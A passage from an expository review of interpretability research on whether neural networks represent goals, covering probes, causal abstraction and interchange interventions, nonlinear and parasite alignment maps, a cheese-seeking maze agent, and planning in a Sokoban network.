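A network can also carry information without using it. Suppose an engineer adds a hidden unit to the planner on the lamp track that copies the lamp's position *t* but has no connection to the output. Deleting the unit would not change the output. Neuroscientists face the same problem when a brain area's activity carries information about faces, and they need to find out whether the brain uses it. Baker and colleagues say that the evidence of use comes from interventions, because stimulating the area makes people see something face-like, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

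A system can do a task perfectly with very little internal information about it. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures with at most eight on-off elements that evolved to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Perfect performers evolved in 13 of 50 populations, some with only two hidden elements. In a similar task, the hidden elements of larger creatures, which had ten each, carried little information about features such as a block's size and direction beyond what the sensors were currently receiving. The amount was about 0.6 bits, less than the 1 bit that a yes-or-no answer can carry. "It tries to catch small blocks" describes these creatures well, but their success doesn't show that they contain a detailed representation of the task.

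### Something to bring about

*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) reports that the philosopher Jerry Fodor pictured mental representations as sitting in "belief boxes" or "desire boxes". The box stands for how the rest of the system uses a representation. If "the door is shut" is in someone's belief box, seeing the door open should remove it, but if it is in their desire box, the same sight should make them get up and shut the door.

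A thermostat has simple representations of both the current temperature and the goal temperature. When the room cools, the reading changes but the setting stays the same, and the heater runs until the reading matches the setting.

The planner's hidden unit is harder to classify. Its value changes from 4 to 0 when someone moves the lamp from cell 4 to cell 0, as a belief should, but it also determines where the agent will end up, as a goal should. We can distinguish *target information*, which concerns where or what the pursued thing is, from the *evaluative standard*, which determines which outcomes count as better. The hidden unit holds only target information. If an engineer reverses the sign of the planner's output, the agent moves away from the lamp even though the hidden unit's value is unchanged. The planner's evaluative standard is in the weights that turn the difference *t* − *p*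 into a step towards the lamp.

Animals also need both information and desire. A hungry mouse and a full one may know equally well where the cheese is, but only the hungry one wants it. Chandler discusses an example from Dretske in which a rat presses a lever when it is hungry and a red light flashes. One internal state indicates the light, and another supplies the desire for food. Some organisms have no separate state that supplies the desire. When a roundworm rubs against certain predatory fungi, the contact triggers a loop that strangles the worm. The fungus has an internal signal for the worm, but its tendency to catch worms is built into its structure.

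Interventions can test separately for target information and an evaluative standard. Changing a system's target information should make it go competently to the wrong place. If its evaluative standard is changed instead, it should pursue something else, or nothing, while its information about the world stays accurate. Mini and colleagues redirected a maze-solving network to a new location, so their result is mainly evidence about target information.

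A system may also represent something other than the goal an observer would name. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Its surroundings help make cheese its goal, because the yellow things there are cheese. They also cite a study of real mice in which El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity that tracked an animal's progress through a task, whatever the goal was. A researcher who looks only for a representation of the goal itself could miss both the representation of yellow and the activity that tracks progress.

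### What a probe can detect

To build a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and label each recording with the fact they are looking for, such as the lamp's position. They train the probe to predict the label from some of the recordings and test it on others. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the activations, while a more powerful probe has hidden units of its own.

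A linear probe can easily decode the lamp's position from the lookup network. Exactly one of the network's 25 hidden units is on at a time, so if the probe gives the unit for (*p*, *t*) the weight *t*, its weighted sum is always the lamp's cell. A probe trained on all 25 situations does perfectly on both lamp networks. A probe trained on 20 situations and tested on the other five still works on the planner, but it fails on the lookup network because the units for those five situations were never on during the probe's training. Testing on new situations can thus show whether a network stores the information in one consistent form, but not whether the network uses it, since the planner's spare unit would pass the same test.

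Probe results also depend on how powerful the probe is. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs a lot of further processing. A powerful enough decoder could do that processing and identify the object. When a powerful probe succeeds, its own computation may therefore be part of the reason. A simple probe may fail only because the information is in a format it can't decode.

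### GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B in their text mazes. The model received the whole grid, with one token per cell, and chose one move at a time. The prompt explained the symbols and told the model to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and their layouts varied from open floor to dense mazes.

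The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Density mattered more: 100% of moves were optimal on open floor and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a quirk of the layout.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. It was also drawn to useless keys. In a test with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Probing for the key's position wouldn't settle whether the model had a weak goal of collecting keys or was merely distracted, because a model that ignored the key could still represent its position.

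For the main grids, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning, and again after it finished. From these activations and a cell's coordinates, a probe classified the cell as agent, goal, wall or open floor. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1% of cells correctly, and a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% correctly. The stronger probe recognised the goal square 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best single guess at the goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It identified walls less reliably.

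The model's reasoning changed what the probes could recover:

| What the probe had to recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each cell | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Longer plans were easier to decode before the model reasoned than after. A probe applied before reasoning predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the layout of the grid towards representing the next action. The results are consistent with this, but the model has usually chosen its move by the time it stops reasoning, so decoding the move from its activations at that point is weak evidence of planning.

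They also asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it represented. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been optimal on the grid that the probe decoded. They concluded that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is the right kind of evidence, since a representation that guides action should explain errors as well as successes. But some matches would occur by chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal on open floor. The reverse comparison also casts doubt on their conclusion. When a move was wrong on the decoded grid, it was right on the real one in 61% to 87% of cases, depending on grid size, probably because the probe had decoded the grid incorrectly.

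At most, these probes found information about the target. A probe learns from differences between examples, but every prompt in the probing experiments contained an instruction to reach the goal square, so the probes could not learn to distinguish a square the model was trying to reach from one it was trying to avoid. A probe might decode the square's position equally well from the activations of a model told to avoid that square.

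The evidence that the model uses this representation is weaker still. Arghal and colleagues tried interchange interventions, replacing activations from one run with those from another in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at all layers at once did change it, though only for certain tokens according to the main text and always according to the appendix.

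The all-layer result shows little about goals. Replacing every layer's activations for the tokens that describe the grid is much like showing the model the other grid, and replacing them for the last token before the move largely copies the other run's answer. The single-layer failures could mean the information is spread across layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, or that the model doesn't use it in the form the probes read. Arghal and colleagues describe establishing a causal link as an open challenge.

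### Reading goal-directedness from activations and weights

Earlier work by Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect whether a network is goal-directed at all, without identifying its goal. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a *sparse* reward, which is close to zero in most states, and finds a near-optimal policy for it. The other does the same with a reward drawn at random from all possible rewards. The score of a policy π is

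*G*(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | random reward)

The idea is that a policy has to look far ahead to collect rare rewards. Xu and Rivera estimate such ratios by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

For language models they used a looser analogy. They fine-tuned Meta's open model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, in one version with a loss that counted every token of each sequence and in another with a loss that counted a single random token. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations. When applied to models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, the classifier correctly ranked them by whether the loss had counted one, ten or all tokens.

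Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The classifier detected how training had scored the models, which is a fact about a structuring cause. Predicting one random token doesn't obviously require a more distant goal than predicting all of them. A loss that counts fewer tokens may also change the model less, and the classifier could have been detecting that difference.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such methods can work. To support their view, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but each task used different clouds. They then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can carry out the same goal in many different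 ways.

Raw weights are a poor input for this purpose. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's output for any input. A layer of ten hidden units can be ordered in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways. A classifier trained on 1,000 lists would have to learn that very different lists can describe the same function.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not say whether their "linear feed-forward" networks had hidden layers. If they had none, there were no hidden units to reorder, and each network's weights would directly give the line separating its two clouds. Failure to tell the tasks apart would then be surprising unless the lines were similar, and it would need an explanation other than hidden goals.

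In either case, a network's weights determine what it does, so any difference in what the networks learned must be in their weights, but these classifiers couldn't extract it. A fairer test would give the classifier each network's outputs on the same set of points, or its weights in a form that ignores the order of the units. The experiment is also weak evidence about goals in the sense that matters here, since a network that sorts points into two groups is not trying to bring anything about. It does suggest that a universal goal detector, trained on some networks and applied to others, would be hard to build, though researchers might still find a goal representation in one particular network.

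### Goals that are written down nowhere

Dennett reported a programmer's remark that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark described the program's play well, but nothing in the program represented getting the queen out or doing anything early. Chandler summarises a possible mechanism from the philosopher Robert Cummins, in which the program is biased towards moving low-value pieces and towards making aggressive moves. Early in a game, low-value pieces can rarely make aggressive moves, so the queen tends to come out.

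The example challenges Fodor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that he held beliefs and desires to be relations between a subject and its mental representations. In Chandler's account, Fodor replies that people do attribute beliefs and desires where no such representation exists, but that these attributions explain nothing. He compares them to loose uses of the word "water". People once applied the word to many liquids, but chemists then found that H₂O was what quenched thirst, so the other uses are derivative. Likewise, in his view, a desire explains behaviour only if an internal state with the right content helps cause it.

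Chandler proposes a middle position. A system *tacitly* desires an outcome if its behaviour has the function of producing that outcome but no internal state has the job of triggering the behaviour. On this view, the chess program tacitly wants its queen out only if early queen moves are a function of its design. Such moves are usually bad chess and could well have been an unintended side effect, in which case the program has no such desire on Chandler's account either.

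"Get the queen out early" is a descriptive objective of this program, and Fodor is right that it does not select the moves. The program's preferences for low-value pieces and aggressive moves select them. In an unusual opening where pawns could attack at once, Cummins's program would leave its queen on its starting square, whereas a program with an explicit bonus for early queen moves might still bring it out.

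A strict reading of Fodor's requirement would also count against the planner. Chandler quotes Dennett's definition of explicit representation, which requires a structured object in the system and a mechanism that reads it. Chandler adds that writers generally want to exclude connection weights. On this definition, the planner explicitly represents the lamp's position, because it stores the position in a unit that later computation reads, but it represents its preference for the lamp only tacitly, in its weights. The planner still comes closer to representing a goal than the chess program does with its queen, because the planner computes its distance from the lamp and acts on the result, while no part of the chess program computes anything about whether the queen is out early.

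## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

If the planner's hidden unit represents the lamp's position, overwriting it with the value for another position should change the action in a way that we can work out beforehand. *Causal abstraction* makes this expectation precise. A simple causal model abstracts a network if every change to the network's activations has the same effect as the corresponding change to the model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a condition that amounts to

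τ(*N* on input *x* after change *i*) = *M* on input τ(*x*) after change τ(*i*)

where *N* is the network, *M* is the causal model, and τ translates the network's inputs, activations and outputs into the model's terms. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then changing the model.

### The test on the lamp track

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes this approach as "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The test has four steps:

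1. *Write a causal model.* For the lamp track, the inputs are the agent's cell *P* and the lamp's cell *T*. A goal variable *G* copies *T*, and the action is sign(*G* − *P*).
2. *Choose an alignment map*, which says which part of the network's activations stands for *G*. In the planner, the obvious candidate is the hidden unit that stores the lamp's position. In the lookup network, it is the hidden layer as a whole.
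3. *Swap activations.* Run the network on a source input and record the part that stands for *G*. Then run it on a base input, but put the recorded values in place of its own. Make the same swap in the causal model. This is an *interchange intervention*.
4. *Score the match.* The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the model's prediction.

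In the base input, the agent is in cell 2 and the lamp in cell 4. In the source input, the agent is in cell 0 and the lamp in cell 1.

| | Base input | Source input | Base input after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Right | Right | Left |
| Planner | Right | Right | Left |
| Lookup network, hidden layer swapped whole | Right | Right | Right |

After the swap, the causal model has an agent in cell 2 and a goal in cell 1, so it outputs sign(1 − 2) = −1, a step left. In the planner, the hidden unit's value changes from 4 to 1, and the rest of the network subtracts 2 and outputs −1. In the lookup network, the unit for (0, 1) turns on instead of the unit for (2, 4), and its stored action is a step right. Swapping only some of the 25 units doesn't produce a step left either, because only those two units are on in either run and both store a step right.

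Over all 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of base and source inputs, the planner's IIA is 100% and the lookup network's is 52%. A swap that changed nothing would also score 52%, because moving the lamp often leaves the correct action the same, so the lookup network's score is not evidence of partial success. The lookup network would score zero on a stricter test that used only pairs like the one in the table, where the predicted action differs from the network's own action on both inputs.

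### Learning the map

The planner is easy to test because one unit holds the lamp's position, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many units and use each unit for several variables. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are 1. Its two hidden units hold 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂, and the network outputs "true" if these two values add up to more than 1.8.

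Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and the causal model has a separate variable for each input. Swapping the variable for *x*₁ should change the output to "true". But swapping the first hidden unit gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". The two hidden values are *x*₁ and *x*₂ rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, swap the first coordinate, and reapply the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the output is "true".

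*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds such a rotation automatically. It rotates a layer's activations for a base and a source input, swaps the chosen coordinates, reverses the rotation, and runs the rest of the network. A loss measures how far the output is from the causal model's prediction, and gradient descent reduces the loss by adjusting the rotation while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher must choose the layer and the number of coordinates to swap, although a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number.

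Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network trained to classify whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are "true" and (A, B, C, C) is "false". A natural algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The IIA for this algorithm reached 100% with a learned rotation, but only 60% with a search over groups of unrotated neurons.

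Researchers may mislabel what a variable represents even when the score is perfect. In another experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. DAS found a part of its activations that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second rotation then split that part almost perfectly into one representation for each word. The part therefore stored the identities of the two words, which later layers could compare, rather than the relation between them. On the lamp track, a part that seems to represent "the lamp is to the right" could likewise record two positions.

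Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on random, untrained networks, which solved the pairs task no better than chance. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were far larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search through.

### When the map does the work

The lookup network failed when its whole hidden layer was swapped, but it passes under a different alignment map. This map treats the active unit as a pair (*p*, *t*). The intervention replaces *t* with the value from the source and turns on the unit for the new pair. In the worked case, (2, 4) becomes (2, 1). The unit for (2, 1) stores a step left, which is what the causal model predicts. The network matches the causal model for all 625 pairs of base and source inputs, so the IIA is 100%.

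Such a map is nonlinear, but the definition of causal abstraction requires only that it be reversible. However, the map, not the network, separates the lamp's position from the agent's and recombines them. The intervention is equivalent to showing the lookup network a different input. It gives the experimenter full control of the output without locating a stored lamp position that the network itself uses. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where in a network each variable is represented.

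Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can be done very generally. With no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
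- For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer lead to that output.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Since a layer's activations identify the input, they also determine what value each of the algorithm's variables should have. The map puts those values in separate coordinates and stores a record of earlier variables in the spare ones. After a swap, the map gives activations that lead to the output the algorithm would produce, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

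Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. Their nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks. On the task of comparing two pairs, the most complex maps reached over 80% IIA on randomly initialised networks, where guessing would give 50%.

They then used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second of the two. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. Such maps could also align it with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. These results go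 beyond the theorem, since none of the models satisfies its fifth assumption. A network that can't do the task contains no working algorithm for the maps to find, so the maps must have learned to do much of the task themselves.

Linear maps were less prone to this. In the largest model, their IIA rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map had almost perfect IIA from the start. Still, the linear maps' IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too may have learned part of the task.

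### Which maps and interventions may count

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and for a minimal notion of implementation they are willing to permit every map. Even a contrived map gives real control, since whoever has it can produce any result the causal model predicts. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

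Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that compares two pairs of inputs. It first computes whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of it records whether the second pair matches, but a reversible map can recover this from the first pair's result and the final answer. Under this map, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair separately. To change the variable for the first pair without changing the one for the second, an experimenter has to replace two of the circuit's functions, including the one that computes the answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard say we might not want to explain the circuit's success by claiming that it represents whether the second pair matches.

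They trace that reluctance to what we want from an explanation. Researchers test a network on a limited set of inputs but usually want to predict what it will do on others, or after more training. A map helps with this only if the network also sets the mapped activations correctly on new inputs, which is unlikely if the map has little to do with how the network works. Sutter and colleagues found that a map failed in this way, with low IIA, when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

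The same check distinguishes the two lamp networks, as it did with probes. A map fitted on 20 pairs of positions still works for the planner on the other five. For the lookup network, the 20 pairs don't show which of the remaining units stands for which of the remaining pairs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that the contrived maps are strikingly hard to find, even with multi-layered reversible networks. This was true of one algorithm Sutter and colleagues tried, in which the internal variable copies the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. But the maps for the sentence task were easy enough to learn, so difficulty of learning is an unreliable safeguard against contrived maps, and testing a map on held-out inputs is a better one.

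Allowing only linear maps would exclude the map that rescued the lookup network, but it might also exclude genuine representations. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. If that remains true, linear maps are a reasonable default for language models, but they may miss representations in other networks.

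### Swaps that open a new pathway

A linear map can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Its toy example is a network that copies its input *x*. The network has three hidden units, holding *x*, 0 and *x*, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always 0, and only the third does the copying.

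Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. An experimenter swaps activations along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The base activations (1, 0, 1) become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the third unit, which normally carries the input, still holds 1. The output changed because the swap activated the dormant second unit. The size of that activation came from the disconnected first unit, whose value differs between the two inputs.

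Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, in a part of the model that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. In another part of GPT-2, they found a direction that did encode the order of the names, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They therefore don't conclude that subspace swaps are useless.

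Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had tested a direction by removing the component that cannot affect the output and checking whether the swap still worked. Wu and colleagues applied the same test to the toy network's third hidden unit, which everyone agrees does the copying. The output after the swap fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer too. This happens because the next layer responds to a particular combination of the hidden units, and a good representation need not align with that combination.

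They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. In the parts of the model where Makelov and colleagues reported illusions, IIA was between 0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the swap moved the model's preference between the two names, and this preference can move substantially without changing the answer. Low IIA is a good reason not to call those directions representations of the name order, but it doesn't remove the worry about a direction with high IIA.

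A variant of the planner shows why the worry remains. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, which holds *t* − *p*, and outputs its sign. It has no separate record of the lamp's position, and swapping its hidden unit in the worked case gives a step right, which fails the test. Suppose an engineer then adds a spare unit that holds *t* + *p* and has no outgoing connections. A rotation can turn the two values into multiples of *t* and *p*. If we swap the coordinate for *t* and rotate back, the spare unit holds 3 and the original unit holds −1, so the network steps left. Using only a rotation, the network now passes for all 625 pairs, even though the added unit has no effect on any action. The pass correctly reflects how the action depends on the two positions, but it does not show that the network computes the action from a stored *t*, and this network does not.

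In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) generalise the problem to any layer with one direction that separates inputs by some feature and another that steers the output. If the feature separates the inputs cleanly enough, an invertible linear map can connect the two directions, whether or not the network itself connects them. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature* and treat the case Makelov and colleagues describe as a special kind.

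The lookup network has both ingredients. Suppose it multiplies each unit's activation by that unit's stored action, adds up the results, and outputs the sign of the total. One direction gives the lamp's cell, as a linear probe does, and another raises or lowers the total. A linear map can link these directions so that a swap adds the source's *t* minus the base's *t* to the total. In the worked case, the total changes from 1 to 1 + (1 − 4) = −2, so the lookup network now steps left. Its IIA over all pairs rises from 52% to 74%.

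No linear map can raise it to 100%. After a linear swap, the total is the sum of one number that depends on the base input and another that depends on the source. The agent must stay put whenever the source's lamp is in the base's cell, so the total must equal *U*(*t*) − *U*(*p*) for some function *U*. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so *U*(1) − *U*(0), *U*(2) − *U*(1) and *U*(2) − *U*(0) must all equal 1. This is impossible because the third difference is the sum of the first two, which would make it 2.

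*Parasite Features* reports experiments on language models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In one deliberately absurd causal model, the verb was plural if the subject was a woman and singular if it was a man. Swaps in Pythia-1b still shifted the verb as this causal model predicted. A more plausible causal model, of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, had a variable for whether to carry a one. Given "27 and 64", a swap from a sum with no carry should change the answer from 91 to 81, and the learned map could produce such changes. But removing the mapped part of the activations lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't normally use the mapped part to carry, but it isn't proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

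The experiments suggest two checks after a successful swap. The first is to delete the mapped part and see whether performance suffers, and the second is to see where the activations for ordinary inputs lie. When the researchers mapped real subject-verb number agreement, the activations for singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms. With the parasite features, the direction that separated the groups was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

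### What a pass shows about an objective

If a network passes the interchange test on new inputs with a simple map, and deleting the mapped part hurts its performance, that is good evidence that it uses a variable with the role *G* has in the causal model. But the swap shows only that the network uses target information, not that *G* is a goal. A network that stores the lamp's position and moves away from it would pass just as well against a causal model whose action is sign(*P* − *G*), and the same unit would stand for *G* in both networks.

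Testing the evaluative standard in the same way requires a variable for it in the causal model. Suppose the lamp track has a third input *S*, which is +1 when the lamp is worth reaching and −1 when it is worth avoiding, so that the action is sign(*S* × (*G* − *P*)). With the agent in cell 2, the lamp in cell 4 and *S* = +1, swapping in *S* from an input where it is −1 should make the agent step left. If it does, and a separate swap of *G* redirects the agent to another cell, the two swaps show that the network uses both a target and a standard.

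This works only if the standard varies between inputs. An interchange intervention can insert only activations that the network produces on some real input, so it can't change a preference that is the same on every input, such as the planner's preference for the lamp. An engineer would have to edit the weights to change that preference, and no source input shows what the edited weights should be.

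## Intervention experiments on trained policies

Researchers have edited the activations of trained networks that solve mazes, push boxes and control robot arms. Many of these edits redirect the agent or change its route. It is harder to show that an edit has affected whatever in the network makes the agent prefer one destination to another.

### A maze network and its misplaced cheese

Mini and colleagues studied a network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights and takes a small image of the maze as input. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" fitted the behaviour about equally well. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner, an example of goal misgeneralization.

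To find out what the choice depends on, Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight line from the fork to the cheese. The larger each distance was, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese.

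The third distance is surprising because an efficient route-finder would count steps through the maze and ignore the straight-line distance to the cheese. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the network to pursue it. The evidence for this is thin. Without the third distance, the model's predictions are still correct 81.7% of the time, and in four of 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the distance's estimated effect was zero or reversed.

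Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals, depending on the context. But a single objective that values both places and penalizes distance could also make its choices vary from maze to maze. Similarly, a shopper who likes two bakeries can go to whichever is nearer without her tastes changing.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and picked out 11 channels that track the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. If the channels matter only because they record where the cheese is, a swap from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing.

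In 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases. Using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the channels probably carry some information besides the cheese's location. As a control, the researchers swapped the activations of 11 random channels and measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

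| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese in the other maze mattered for the cheese-tracking channels but hardly mattered for the random ones. Mini and colleagues admit that these effects are weaker than expected if the channels only tracked the cheese.

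To test whether actions changed in the right direction, which counting the changes doesn't show, the researchers set one activation in channel 55 to a high value at a chosen position. Editing this one activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, often made the agent walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

They measured their control over the agent by the geometric mean of its move probabilities along the shortest route to each square. On 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per move, the agent would follow a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Real cheese attracted it more strongly than any of the edits, so other parts of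 the network must also respond to cheese.

### Where the cheese is and whether to pursue it

When the swapped activations came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went to that cheese's position. When they came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent usually went to the corner instead, as it often does when real cheese is far away. The swap changed the apparent location of the cheese, but the rule for choosing between cheese and corner seems to have stayed the same.

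In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese, subtracted those for the same maze without it, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often behaved just as if someone had removed it from the maze. Adding the vector did not make the agent any more likely to go for the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. It is more plausible that subtracting the vector hides the cheese than that it reduces how much the network values cheese. If the vector had set that value, adding it should have had some effect, and the exact position of the cheese should not have mattered.

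A second vector is a better candidate for a motive. The researchers made it by comparing a maze with an altered copy in which the agent could get further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the corner less attractive. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner and that the vector raises it. The vector might instead carry information about where the corner is. Either way, these experiments don't identify the evaluative standard that settles whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner.

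### Steering a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent must push four boxes onto four target squares in an 8 by 8 grid. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries activations over from one move to the next. Its designers did not build in a planning procedure or a model of how moves change the board.

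Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They looked for plans with linear probes. For each square, one probe predicted from the activations whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Each had just 160 parameters, so they are unlikely to have learned to work out the moves themselves.

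The decoded moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over the first few moves, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when a problem arose. In one level, the network first routed two boxes to the same target, then rerouted the box that had an alternative. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans came to match its later behaviour more closely.

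To test whether the plans influence behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent takes by default, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction to the start of the long one. The routes were for the agent in 200 levels and for a box in another 200, with each set made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length.

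| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and some worked much better than others. This may be because the levels have only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one can send the agent along the other. The box result for the third layer is the most convincing, since random vectors almost never succeeded there.

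### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

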